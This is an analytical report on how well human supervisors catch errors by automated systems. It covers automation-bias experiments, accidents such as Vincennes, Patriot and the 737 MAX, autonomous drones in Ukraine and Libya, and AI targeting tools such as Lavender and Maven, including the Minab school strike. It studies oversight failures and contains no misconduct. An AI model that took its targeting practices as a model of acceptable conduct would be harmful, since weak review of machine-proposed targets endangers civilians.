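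A weakness of the treaty is that it would not bind the countries most likely to build these weapons. The United States, Russia, China and India never joined the mine ban, and no nuclear-armed state has joined the nuclear weapons ban. Members can also leave when they feel threatened. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland, which all border Russia, have withdrawn from the mine ban since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine.

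Russia calls discussion in other forums counterproductive, and Türkiye and Britain also want the work to stay in the CCW. Under the new mandate, they can argue until 2028 that the expert group should have its two years.

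## Whether human supervisors catch the machine's errors

Every position described so far, except machine priority, relies on someone noticing that a machine has gone wrong and acting in time. Negotiators in Geneva relied on this when they asked for weapons that people can deactivate. The Pentagon relies on it when it exempts supervised guns from senior review, and aviation authorities do when they count on a crew to disconnect a faulty autopilot. Psychologists have tested for decades how well people do this, and official investigators have reconstructed several accidents in which people failed to do it.

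### The work that automation leaves to people

Engineers automate the parts of a job that they know how to specify and leave the rest to an operator. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, argued that this gives people the hardest tasks while taking away the practice they need to do them. Her examples came mainly from industrial plants, with some from aircraft cockpits.

An operator may have to take over when the automatic system fails. Manual skills fade without use, so someone who has watched a plant for years may overcorrect and make it swing from one extreme to the other. The operator also needs more skill than usual, because the plant is already behaving strangely, and needs to know what it has been doing. Bainbridge noted that people who ran plants by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process, but someone who must take over suddenly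 has no time to do this. She also reported a concern that the first supervisors of automated plants were relying on skills they had learned from manual control, which their successors would never acquire.

After about half an hour, even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention on a display where almost nothing happens. Designers therefore add alarms, but then someone has to notice when an alarm fails. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve the problem, because people can write down numbers without paying attention to them.

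People also struggle to check a computer that decides faster than they do and takes more factors into account. The operator can judge only whether its decisions look acceptable in general. If engineers installed the computer because human judgement was not good enough for the task, the operator's judgement may not be good enough to check it.

Bainbridge accepted that some failures happen too fast for people to respond. She wrote that a plant needs a reliable automatic response to any fault that develops within seconds and without warning, and that the plant should not be built if such a response is impossible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable.

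### Students, pilots and false instructions

Automation bias is the tendency to act on a machine's advice, or on the absence of a warning, despite available evidence to the contrary. People make an error of omission when they miss a problem because the machine did not report it, and an error of commission when they follow a wrong instruction from the machine.

Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published the best-known experiment on both errors in 1999. They asked 80 students to do a simplified version of a pilot's work on a computer. The students used a joystick to keep a moving target centred, watched a set of gauges, and pressed a button whenever their aircraft passed a point on a map. Half had an automatic aid that announced events and told them what to do. The researchers warned these students that the aid sometimes failed but the gauges and map were always right.

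The aid handled 88 of 100 events correctly, missed six and gave a false instruction on the other six. *Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA, gives the average scores.

| Events | Correct responses with the aid | Correct responses without it |
|---|---|---|
| 88 that the aid handled correctly | 83.03 | 71.85 |
| 6 that the aid missed | 3.56 | 5.82 |
| 6 with a false instruction from the aid | 2.08 | 6, as there was no instruction to follow |

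Students with the aid missed 41% of the events it failed to announce, while students without it missed 3% of the same events. Those with the aid also followed 65% of its false instructions, although the correct information was on the same screen. On average, they thought the aid was less reliable than it was, so blind faith does not explain these errors. Students who felt that the aid relieved them of responsibility made more errors.

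Even so, the aid improved the overall score from about 84 to 89. It added about 11 correct responses per student and took away about six. Whether that is an improvement in practice depends on the consequences of the errors. The score counts every event equally, but an army could not treat missing a rocket launcher and attacking a bus as equal mistakes.

Professional pilots made similar errors in a more realistic simulator, according to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000). Before a simulated flight from Los Angeles to San Francisco, researchers reminded the pilots that they could check five other signs of an engine fire. When the warning system falsely reported a fire, nearly all the pilots shut down the engine. Afterwards, they wrote that such a message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire.

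In a 2010 review, *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, the psychologists Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey concluded that complacency and bias affect experts as well as novices, and teams as well as individuals. They attributed much of the problem to attention, because people neglect an automated task mainly when they have other work to do. It is often reasonable to look away from something that nearly always works, so a machine that rarely fails may get the least effective supervision. In a 1993 experiment by Parasuraman and colleagues, people doing several tasks noticed only about a third of an automatic monitor's failures when its reliability was constant, compared with about 80% when it varied.

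### Identifying aircraft with advice

Few of these experiments concerned military decisions. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. They then usually received advice, which the researchers attributed to either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The advice was right or wrong at random.

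The researchers expected people who knew a little about AI to rely on it most, and found a modest effect. After AI advice, the estimated chance of changing an answer was 20% for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25% for those in the middle and 16% for those with the most. Telling participants that the algorithm had undergone extensive testing raised the chance by less than two percentage points. These figures include both people who corrected a wrong answer and people who abandoned a correct one, so they don't measure how often people made mistakes.

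*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) repeated the experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 members of the earlier sample who were of similar age and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where people could check the advice against the picture, the estimated chance of following wrong AI advice was 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public. The cadets also paid more attention to how well tested their adviser was. They changed their answers nearly twice as often when the researchers described it as extensively tested.

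This result is encouraging, but it does not show that military training caused the difference. The cadets volunteered, knew more about AI and took the test three years after the public did. They were also not yet officers, and they took the test at a desk, not in combat.

Kahn and colleagues also looked for algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a machine's advice even when it is likely to be right. They report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials. This figure is doubtful because the paper describes an analysis limited to cases in which the algorithm contradicted a person's first answer, but the totals suggest that it also included cases of agreement. If 236 cadets each did five easy rounds and received AI advice in four conditions out of nine, they would complete about 524 such trials, and the reported rate for cadets is based on 516. Cadets who were right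 from the start and received advice that agreed with them may therefore have been counted as rejecting correct advice. The difference between the groups in following wrong advice would probably remain after a recount, since the cadets did better in practice and so had more correct answers to abandon.

People were much easier to sway in a simulation of decisions to kill. Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, asked participants to tell enemy fighters from civilians under deliberately uncertain conditions. When a robot disagreed at random, participants reversed their decisions in most cases, and their accuracy fell substantially. They had little to check the robot's answer against, unlike the cadets, who could look at the wing shape again. A person approving a target from a blurred image may have much the same problem.

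### What a review removes

Suppose, with invented numbers, that software proposes 1,000 targets, that 10% of the proposals are wrong, and that human reviewers catch a fifth of the wrong ones:

0.10 × (1 − 0.20) = 0.08

The reviewers catch 20 mistaken targets and approve the other 80, which make up 8% of all proposals. An official could still truthfully tell a parliament that the weapon never fires without human approval.

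Even the 20 caught errors may overstate what the reviewers achieve. Someone who rejected every fifth proposal without looking would also catch about a fifth of the errors. That would leave 800 approved targets, 80 of them wrong, which is the same 10% error rate as the software alone. A review is useful only if people reject wrong proposals at a higher rate than correct ones, so an army would need to measure both rates.

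Additional reviewers help if they make different mistakes. If each one independently caught a fifth of the remaining errors, it would take 21 reviewers to bring the share of missed errors below 1%. But if they all look at the same blurred image and the same high-confidence label, the later ones may add almost nothing.

Improving the software works better than adding reviewers, even if people become less careful as a result. If 1% of proposals were wrong and reviewers caught 5% of those, 0.95% of all proposals would be errors that reviewers missed. That is far lower than 8%, although almost none of the improvement comes from human review.

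Speed can cancel the benefit of human review. A staff that chooses 20 targets a day by hand and gets 5% wrong makes one wrong choice a day. If it adopts software that proposes 200 targets a day, and reviewers miss errors in 8% of the proposals, it approves 16 wrongful attacks a day, even though the error rate has less than doubled.

### Four failures

In the cases below, investigators established in some detail what people knew, how long they had and what they could still change.

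| Case | What the people knew | Time | What they could change |
|---|---|---|---|
| USS *Vincennes*, 1988 | Correct data on their consoles, but false reports from colleagues | About 3 minutes 40 seconds | Hold fire, at some risk to the ship |
| Patriot and British Tornado, 2003 | The computer classed the aircraft as a missile | About a minute | Hold fire, at some risk to the battery |
| Air France 447, 2009 | Airspeed readings were unreliable, and a stall warning sounded | 4 minutes 23 seconds | Almost everything at first, much less after the stall |
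| Lion Air 610, 2018 | Nobody had told them about the system that was pushing the nose down | About 12 minutes, with seconds to answer each push | Counter it or cut power to the trim motor |
| Ethiopian 302, 2019 | The system existed, and there was a procedure for stopping it | About 6 minutes | Cut the power, then turn a wheel that was too stiff |

### USS *Vincennes*

On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when an airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that the Iranian air force also used. Seven minutes later the ship shot it down, killing all 290 people aboard.

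The Aegis combat system on the USS Vincennes collected correct information about Iran Air Flight 655 before the crew shot it down in 1988. The Navy's investigation, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, established from the ship's recordings that the aircraft had climbed steadily within a civil air corridor and transmitted a civilian transponder code. But a sailor also reported a code associated with military aircraft, which his equipment had probably picked up from another plane at the airport. Someone checked a list of airline flights and missed this one. As the aircraft came closer, a crew member called out that it was descending towards the ship, although the consoles showed it climbing.

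Fogarty concluded that stress and the expectation of an attack had led crew members to unconsciously distort the data to fit that expectation. An officer did warn that the aircraft might be a commercial flight, and the captain acknowledged the warning. The captain of a nearby frigate had judged that the aircraft was not a threat, though his own ship was not in a gunfight.

Aegis supplied data from which the crew could have worked out that the aircraft was climbing and probably civilian, but it did not label the aircraft as an airliner for them to overrule. Kahn and colleagues, who cite the case as an example of algorithm aversion, therefore claim more than Fogarty's findings support when they state that Aegis correctly identified a civilian airliner. The crew's mistake was largely a misreading of correct data, which the display made easier. The control room's large screens did not show altitude,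 so crew members had to read it from small numerical displays and work out the trend themselves. Some later analysts also suspect that the system had reassigned the airliner's original track number to a distant aircraft that really was descending.

The *Vincennes* shootdown is poor evidence that people trust machines too much. The captain could have waited, but he believed an enemy fighter was closing on his ship, and nobody corrected him before he gave the order to fire.

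### The Patriot shootings

In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down a British Tornado on 23 March and a US Navy F/A-18 on 2 April. The two accidents killed three airmen.

The British defence ministry's board of inquiry found that the Patriot's computer had classed the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The aircraft's path fitted the broad criteria for one, and its identification signal was probably not working. The battery's communications equipment had not arrived from the United States, so the crew had to radio headquarters through another battery and lacked the wider picture of the airspace. They had about a minute to decide whether to fire. They had been trained to react quickly and trust the system, with little instruction on how to recognise a false alarm.

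The crew were in the loop in the ordinary sense, because they decided to fire, but almost all their information about the target came from the system they were supposed to check. The board thought that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed. That is easier to see in hindsight, since waiting would have given a real missile time to reach them.

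The system also mistook the aircraft targeted in April for a missile. Horowitz and Kahn attribute the shootings to a chain of human and machine failures, made easier by an organisational habit of leaving the automatic settings on. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reached a similar view in 2005. It said the system was designed for heavy missile attacks, but in this war coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties and the Patriots engaged only nine enemy missiles.

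Even a rare error matters when so many friendly aircraft are flying. Suppose the Patriot recognised all nine missiles and mistook one friendly sortie in 10,000 for a missile. It would raise about four false alarms, so nearly a third of its 13 alarms would be for friendly aircraft. Training operators to treat every alarm as a missile therefore gives them the wrong expectation.

### Air France 447

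On 1 June 2009, ice crystals blocked the airspeed probes on an Air France Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris. The autopilot disconnected, and the flight computers dropped the protection that normally prevents a stall. The aircraft hit the Atlantic 4 minutes and 23 seconds later, killing all 228 people aboard.

According to the final report by the BEA, the French accident investigation agency, the co-pilot at the controls pulled the nose up and climbed to about 38,000 feet, where the aircraft stalled. A stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds. He kept pulling back for most of the descent, although the remedy for a stall is to lower the nose. The captain, who had been resting, returned about a minute and a half after the autopilot disconnected and did not identify the stall either.

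The crew could see that their speed readings were wrong, but no instrument directly showed the angle at which the air was meeting the wings. The warning was also confusing. When the measured speed became very low, the computers rejected the sensor data and silenced the warning, so it could start again when the co-pilot correctly lowered the nose and the readings became valid.

Bainbridge had described this situation 26 years earlier. The automation disengaged at the most difficult moment, leaving the aircraft to pilots who had little practice in flying by hand at high altitude, where the margin for error is small. They had full legal authority and working controls. For the first minute they could have saved the aircraft simply by holding a steady attitude and engine power, but they did not understand what was happening.

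The BEA also studied about a dozen earlier incidents in which airspeed readings failed on aircraft of this family, and those crews regained control of the situation. Supervisors catch some failures, but these cases rarely become well known, so a list of disasters can't show how often supervision works.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Lion Air Flight 610 crashed off Indonesia in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed in March 2019. Together they killed 346 people.

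Both aircraft had software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which lowered the nose by moving the horizontal tail if a sensor indicated that the nose was too high. It used only one of the two available sensors at a time. In each accident that sensor gave a false reading, and MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down, starting again a few seconds after the pilots corrected it.

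Boeing had assumed that pilots would recognise such a fault as a runaway tail motor and respond within a few seconds. It therefore rated an unwanted activation in normal flight as "major" rather than catastrophic. An American congressional committee later found that one of Boeing's test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator and had considered the result catastrophic. Along with the fault, the pilots of Flight 610 faced a shaking control column and false speed and altitude warnings, and their manuals did not mention MCAS.

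Indonesia's investigators found that the Lion Air captain had countered MCAS more than 20 times before he handed over to the first officer, who corrected it less strongly. The aircraft then dived into the sea. The day before, a different crew, with an off-duty pilot also in the cockpit, had faced the same fault on the same aircraft. They cut power to the tail motor and landed safely. The fault was therefore survivable, but only if the crew could diagnose it among several misleading alarms.

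Before the Ethiopian accident, Boeing had told pilots how to stop the tail from moving, and the crew cut the electric power that moved it. They then had to move the tail with a hand wheel, but the aircraft was flying so fast that air loads made the wheel too hard to turn. They restored the electric power, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. American and French investigators objected that Ethiopia's final report paid too little attention to the crew's actions, including leaving the engines near take-off thrust. Their criticism is fair, but it doesn't justify Boeing's assumption that pilots would respond correctly, since a safe design should not depend on pilots doing everything right in the first minutes of a flight.

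Boeing later changed MCAS so it compares both sensors, acts only once per event and cannot overpower the pilots. These changes limit the harm the software can do before anyone diagnoses the fault.

### Remedies with evidence behind them

Training has mixed results. In a second experiment with 144 students, Skitka found that explaining automation bias reduced the average number of false instructions they followed from 3.84 out of six to 2.59, but did not help them notice events that the aid missed. Telling students that they must verify every instruction, showing the word "Verify" on the screen, and adding a second crew member made no clear difference. Letting people experience automation failures during training seems more useful. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey found in 2008 that it made operators check an aid more thoroughly, though it did not eliminate the problem.

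Displays can make an error easier to notice. After the *Vincennes* investigation, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff asked the Navy to consider showing on the large screens whether an aircraft was climbing or descending. This would have addressed a specific mistake and might have helped that crew, but findings from one accident can't show how much a new display reduces errors overall. The effort of correcting the machine also matters. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people were less likely to correct a wrong AI suggestion when doing so took extra work. An army should therefore expect more approvals if approving a target takes one click and rejecting it requires a written explanation.

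Any real check takes time, but evidence on how time affects automation bias is inconsistent. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of AI advice in pathology, notes that the effect of time pressure may depend on the task. A short delay might have saved the Patriot crew from their mistake. The Air France pilots had over four minutes and did not use them well, because more time helps only if people can learn something during it.

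**Independent information** is the safeguard with the clearest rationale. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado needed a source that did not depend on the Patriot's classification, and MCAS needed data from the aircraft's second sensor. But someone also has to use the information. Skitka's students had perfectly reliable gauges and followed the aid anyway. Asking people to reach their own judgement before they see the machine's is a plausible safeguard, but it is not sufficient, because Holbrook's participants did this and still changed their minds.

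These remedies are of little use when nobody has time to check. *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design* reports that full automation often works best for rigid tasks where failure is unlikely, but that choosing how much to automate is harder when circumstances keep changing. If nobody can check a weapon while it searches for targets near a town, civilians there depend on the limits its commander set before launch.

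### From the laboratory to war

Laboratory experiments probably exaggerate automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found that many studies that detected it had used paid online workers, who had no stake in the task and an incentive to finish quickly. Studies of experts doing tasks similar to their own work found weaker effects or none. An intelligence analyst may know a district well enough to notice that the software has marked a school, but a student would not.

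Other differences suggest that supervision will be worse in war. Skitka's aid failed on 12 events out of 100, and the advice in the aircraft experiments was wrong about half the time. A system that an army trusts enough to deploy should fail much less often, so people may watch it less carefully. The participants were rested and safe, and no enemy was trying to fool the software. Soldiers may work for weeks with little sleep, under commanders who want more targets. They may never learn that they approved a wrong target, whereas a pilot who follows bad advice usually finds out quickly.

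The experiments are therefore more useful for showing how supervision fails than for predicting how often it will fail in a particular army. No armed force appears to have published the share of wrong proposals that its reviewers catch. An army could measure this share by secretly inserting known errors into the proposals, much as airport security services project images of weapons into scans of real luggage. It would have to remove every inserted target before anyone could attack it. It would also have to limit the number of insertions because, as Bainbridge foresaw, operators who see too many artificial failures stop trusting the machine when it is right.

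## How much human control there is in current wars

Armies don't publish records of who made each decision in an attack, so the evidence about human control in current wars varies widely in quality. Officials speak on the record but have a reputation to protect. Soldiers and manufacturers know the equipment but may want to advertise it. Anonymous insiders can describe practices that their superiors wouldn't admit, but readers can't check their accounts. Analysts who rely on videos of strikes have the weakest evidence, because a video rarely shows who chose the target.

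### Piloted drones, proposed targets and attacks without a pilot

News reports about AI in war often confuse remotely piloted drones, decision-support systems and weapons that complete an attack on their own. When software proposes a target and a person approves it, an ordinary weapon may carry out the strike. The missiles that hit a school in the Iranian town of Minab in February 2026 were Tomahawks, a type that dates from the 1980s.

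Even when a weapon completes an attack without human help after launch, a person may have chosen its target. A drone that keeps following a truck its pilot has marked is much less autonomous than one that searches for trucks itself.

American commanders distinguish AI that supports the kill chain from AI that controls it, according to Task & Purpose's *AI is meant to speed up 'kill chain,' not control it*. Under this distinction, a person gives the order, but it doesn't establish how much that person knows about the target.

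### Jamming over Ukraine

A drone pilot needs video coming back from the drone and a radio link to steer it. A jammer drowns out these signals with noise on the same frequencies. In open air, a signal's power falls with the square of the distance, and an attacking drone flies away from its pilot and towards any jammer that protects the target. If the pilot's transmitter is 10 kilometres from the drone and an equally powerful jammer is 500 metres away, the jamming arrives 400 times stronger:

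(10,000 ÷ 500)² = 400

Hills and buildings also block the link as the drone descends. The link is therefore most likely to fail in the last seconds of the flight, usually after the pilot has chosen a target. Software on the drone can finish the approach without it.

Dmytro Zhluktenko, a former drone operator who is now an analyst with Ukraine's 413th regiment of unmanned systems, told Business Insider that many Ukrainian drones have a function called target lock. According to his description, relayed in El HuffPost's *Ucrania combate con drones que siguen solos hasta el objetivo*, the operator identifies and marks a target on the screen. The software then tracks it through the camera and corrects the drone's course, with or without the operator. Zhluktenko added that steep dives can break a drone's satellite link even without jamming.

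*Jamming tvinger frem KI-droner i Ukraina* (Valle, 2026), a Norwegian report from June, similarly describes pilots flying by hand and neural networks steering the last part of the flight. Several other articles repeat the interview with Zhluktenko, so there are fewer independent witnesses than articles. But Ukrainian companies openly sell modules that steer drones this way, which makes target lock the best-documented form of autonomy in the war.

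With target lock, a person still decides which object the drone attacks and when. The Pentagon would class such a drone as semi-autonomous, like a "fire and forget" missile. But if the link to the drone fails, the pilot cannot break off the attack when a civilian approaches the target, or correct the software if it starts following another object.

Both armies also get around jamming without autonomy, by flying drones that trail a thin optical fibre. A radio jammer cannot block the fibre, so the pilot keeps control until impact, although the fibre adds weight, limits the range and can snag.

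Jamming of satellite navigation has led to a different kind of automation. *Russia equips Geran attack drones with image-based navigation using Google map imagery* (Murdoch, 2026) reports a warning from the Ukrainian defence adviser Serhii Beskrestnov that Russian drones now navigate using stored images of the terrain. Beskrestnov is on the opposing side in the war, though he monitors Russian drone signals near the front. Even if he is right, this automates the drones' route and not the choice of target.

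In June 2025, Ukrainian forces used trucks to smuggle drones close to Russian airfields and, by their own count, hit 41 aircraft. Dnes.bg, a Bulgarian news site, reports Ukraine's claim that some drones lost their signal, used AI to continue along a planned route, and armed their warheads automatically when they detected their targets. Ukraine had an obvious reason to publicise the raid's sophistication. People had chosen the airfields in advance, and parked bombers are military by nature, but if the claim is accurate, the drones completed part of the targeting without a pilot.

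There is less evidence of drones that search for targets on their own. In UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication*, a Ukrainian expert describes an operator guiding a drone to an area where it looks for and identifies its target. The article also claims that AI selects or recognises targets in nearly every published video of long-range strikes on Russian supply vehicles, but a video of a drone following a truck that a pilot had marked a minute earlier could look the same. Zhluktenko maintains that humans remain significantly involved in every system now deployed, especially in choosing the target. Campaigners' reports of isolated strikes by drones acting independently may also be true, but nobody has published a count.

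The expert in the UNN article expected operators to remain because a drone that flies 200 kilometres alone may make an error on the way and threaten civilians or its own side. An army might accept that risk over a trench line that civilians left long ago, but the risk would be much harder to justify near a city.

### The Kargu-2 in Libya

A UN panel that monitored the arms embargo on Libya produced the most famous claim about an autonomous attack. Its March 2021 report described fighting a year earlier, when forces loyal to the Libyan commander Khalifa Haftar retreated from Tripoli. According to the panel, the government's side hunted down convoys and retreating fighters with armed drones or with lethal autonomous weapon systems such as the Kargu-2, a small Turkish loitering munition. The panel wrote that the autonomous weapons had been programmed to attack without a data link to an operator,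 and called this a "fire, forget and find" capability.

The panel did not write that a robot had killed people on its own for the first time, although many headlines then announced this. It did not identify anyone whom a Kargu-2 had killed, or any specific attack that one had carried out without an operator. It listed the weapon alongside piloted drones and other loitering munitions, any of which could have hit the convoys, and did not explain how it knew which mode the operators had used. The head of STM, the manufacturer, later said the Kargu-2 could not select and attack a target unless an operator pressed a button, but STM had a commercial interest in denying the story.

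The panel's report is good evidence that the weapon was in Libya but weak evidence of how it was used. Investigators can identify a model from its wreckage, but they can't tell who picked the target unless they also recover the munition's data.

### Lavender in Gaza

In April 2024 the sister publications +972 and Local Call reported on Lavender, a program used to mark people in Gaza as suspected members of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad, according to six Israeli intelligence officers who spoke anonymously. The officers said it had marked as many as 37,000 people in the first weeks of the war, according to *From 50 Targets a Year to 100 a Day* (2026), a summary of the dispute.

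In *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system*, a netzpolitik.org interview, the legal researcher Taylor Kate Woodcock and the computer scientist Rainer Rehak explain how Lavender works. The system gives each person in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for likely ties to an armed group, and everyone above a chosen threshold becomes a potential target. Its results go to other systems and people, who schedule attacks by aircraft, artillery or troops; Lavender itself fires no weapons. Whoever sets the threshold has real control, because lowering it adds people whom the software rates as less likely to be fighters. Woodcock and Rehak studied Lavender from outside, so their account depends on the accuracy of published reporting.

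The claimed error rate came from inside the army. An intelligence unit checked a random sample and put Lavender's accuracy at 90%, after which the army approved its extensive use, according to the sources relayed by Ynetnews. If the same rate applied to the whole list, the number of people wrongly marked would be:

37,000 × 0.10 = 3,700

That is not an estimate of wrongful deaths, because outsiders do not know how many people on the list the army attacked or what the unit counted as a correct identification.

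In a passage quoted by Longreads (2024), one officer said he normally spent about 20 seconds on a target before authorising a bombing, just to make sure the marked person was male. At that speed, one person could check all 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or roughly five working weeks. Checking for a man's name or voice may catch a woman whom the software has marked by mistake, but it doesn't show whether a man belongs to Hamas. This looks like a very weak safeguard, even compared with the earlier experiments, in which reviewers could check the machine's advice against a picture. But this is one officer's account of his own habits, and others may have taken longer.

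The Israeli military rejected the story on the day of publication, saying it did not use an AI system to identify terrorist operatives, according to The Washington Times (2024). In a reply to the *Guardian*, quoted in Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024), it called Lavender "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence. In June 2024 it added that appearing in the database did not by itself make someone a lawful target. It also said that analysts using another tool, Habsora, which points them towards buildings and other objects, had to investigate each suggestion independently and get an authorised officer's approval.

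Some of these statements are compatible with the officers' accounts, since an army can require an independent check while officers under pressure spend 20 seconds on it. But the claim that no AI system identifies operatives contradicts what the six officers said Lavender did, and the army has not released records that could settle the matter. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, an analysis from the British defence think tank RUSI, concludes that outsiders cannot fully judge the claims without access to the systems. Human Rights Watch (2024) found that four Israeli digital tools relied on faulty data and inexact approximations, but it too lacked full access to Lavender's inputs.

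Aviv Kochavi, a former head of the Israeli military, said publicly that it had gone from producing 50 targets a year in Gaza to 100 in one day during the fighting of May 2021, with help from the Habsora targeting system. These figures show how fast the army could propose targets, but not how many it struck or how many proposals were wrong.

The testimony as a whole is credible because several insiders described practices that reflected badly on themselves. The one-in-ten error rate and the 20-second figure are often repeated, but they remain unaudited claims.

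### The first day of strikes on Iran

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. The *Washington Post* reported that American forces struck 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours with help from the Maven Smart System, a military platform from the software company Palantir. The News International's *Anthropic’s AI tool Claude central to US campaign in Iran* (2026) reprints the opening of the *Post* article, which relies on three people familiar with the system.

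According to Oninvest's *Anthropic's AI played a key role in U.S. strikes on Iran*, the *Post*'s sources said that Maven, with the language model Claude built into it, had suggested hundreds of targets, supplied their coordinates and ranked them. Some later accounts went further and claimed that AI had identified about 1,000 targets. American planners had kept files on Iranian sites for years, so the number of targets struck does not show how many the software found.

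Officials confirmed that they used AI but denied that it made the decisions. Captain Timothy Hawkins, a spokesman for U.S. Central Command, said the tools screened incoming data and generated "points of interest" for analysts, but he declined to name the tools (Manson, *US military relying on AI as tool to speed Iran operations*, 2026). Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads the command, said in a video on 11 March that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot" and that AI could do in seconds work that used to take hours or days (DefenseScoop, *Centcom commander touts use of AI in fight against Iran*, 2026). Neither said how long a person spent on each target.

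CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* uses public demonstrations and company documents to explain the steps in a strike made with Maven. Image-recognition software puts a yellow box around a possible target in live video. A user selects it, and Maven lists the aircraft or other weapons that could strike it, with their distance, fuel and time to arrive. The user picks one, orders the strike and watches the result, all through the same interface. Analysts remain responsible for checking the software's labels.

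The savings in staff are large. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, a US Army corps with about 20 people in its targeting cell matched the performance of a cell that had needed more than 2,000 in the 2003 Iraq war. That need not mean a hundredth of the thought per target. Drew Cukor, Maven's founding director, recalled that analysts used to spend only 3% of their time on analysis and the rest gathering data. If that applied to all 2,000 people, their analysis amounted to the full-time work of:

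2,000 × 0.03 = 60 people

Twenty people who no longer had to gather any data would therefore give each target about a third of the attention it got before. This estimate combines two rough claims, but it shows how software can remove drudgery and still leave people less time to think about each target.

Faster processing can also save lives. Patricia Brennan, a US Air Force officer, writes in The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* that AI reportedly cut the time needed to warn aircrews of threats from 20 or 30 minutes to two or three seconds. The case for speed is strongest for warnings like these, because a pilot who turns away from a false alarm does little harm, while attacking a falsely identified target is far more dangerous.

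### The school in Minab

Two Tomahawks struck an elementary school in Minab on the first day and killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports what officials involved in the Pentagon's inquiry said went wrong. The school stood on land that had belonged to a military compound. Walls separated it from the compound by about 2017, and a 2018 satellite image shows a football pitch and play markings. An American analyst noticed changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database.

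The site was therefore still labeled a facility of Iran's Revolutionary Guard when it was entered into Maven, which recommended it as a target for the first day. Maven did in minutes much of the work on target lists that used to take staff hours, and some personnel expected it to flag outdated information. Hegseth's cuts to the Pentagon's civilian-protection units had also reduced the command's team from ten people to one, and nobody from those units reviewed the site.

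How much AI was to blame is disputed. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) recounts that officials told the *New York Times* in March that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error. In September, officials describing the inquiry blamed over-reliance on AI, among other failures. Palantir responded that it was not responsible for the underlying data and that nothing showed its software was at fault. These accounts can largely be reconciled, because people failed to correct the record years before the war and a faster process then gave them fewer chances to notice the mistake. There is no public evidence that software decided by itself to attack the school.

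A reviewer who saw only the label had good reason to approve the strike, but a recent satellite picture might have prevented it. The Patriot crew in 2003 also needed independent information. Software might also help. After the strike, Palantir added a function that looks for reasons to disqualify a target, and a person familiar with the work said it had already caught some anomalies.

The September account is unusually detailed, but it comes from unnamed officials who could share only part of what they knew. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that the Pentagon had still not released its findings by late November.

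### Hurried approval and a small empty area

Most proposed rules on autonomous weapons would not have applied to the Minab strike. The Geneva definition leaves out decision-support systems such as Maven, and a Tomahawk sent to fixed coordinates does not select its target. The ordinary law of armed conflict still requires the attacker to verify the target, but the extra safeguards states discussed in Geneva, such as limits on area and running time, would not have applied.

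Stop Killer Robots told Bloomberg that decision support leaves a "dangerously thin" line between recommending a strike and carrying it out. Human approval can still be a valuable check if the person has enough time and information to refuse, but it is nearly worthless if it has become automatic, as usually happens when automation bias is combined with a heavy workload.

In the invented figures used earlier, reviewers who caught a fifth of the software's errors left 80 wrongful attacks per 1,000 proposals. The weapon that searched 4 km² and attacked without human approval made 0.02 wrong engagements per mission, or 20 per 1,000 missions, a quarter as many. Many of its missions might find no target, though, so it could also destroy far fewer real targets. If it searched 400 km² and could fire repeatedly, it would make 2,000 wrong engagements per 1,000 missions, far more than the hurried reviewers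 let through.

A careful reviewer can look at the particular object before the strike, a check that no boundary on a map provides. The boundary also depends on good intelligence. A commander who relied on the database that mislabelled the Minab school could just as easily have sent an autonomous weapon to an area that was no longer empty. A rule based only on whether a person approved the attack treats the worst review the same as the best. It may also place heavier duties on the use of a tightly confined autonomous weapon than on an attack approved after either kind of review.

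### Records that would settle the disputes

Outsiders can often establish what a weapon hit, and sometimes which weapon it was, but they cannot see what an operator's screen displayed, how long the operator looked at it, or how many proposals the staff rejected. Shabibi (2026) points out in *Maven's dawn* that even the number of American strikes that Maven's image-recognition software has aided since 2017 is classified.

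| Claim | Best public evidence | Strength | Record that would settle it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ukrainian drones finish attacks after losing contact | A named soldier and products on sale | Good | Times at which the pilot marked the target and the link failed |
| Some drones in Ukraine choose their own targets | Analysts, campaigners and Ukraine's account of one raid | Limited | Mission settings and a log showing that no pilot marked the target |
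| A Kargu-2 attacked people by itself in Libya | A UN panel's brief description | Weak | The munition's mode and flight data |
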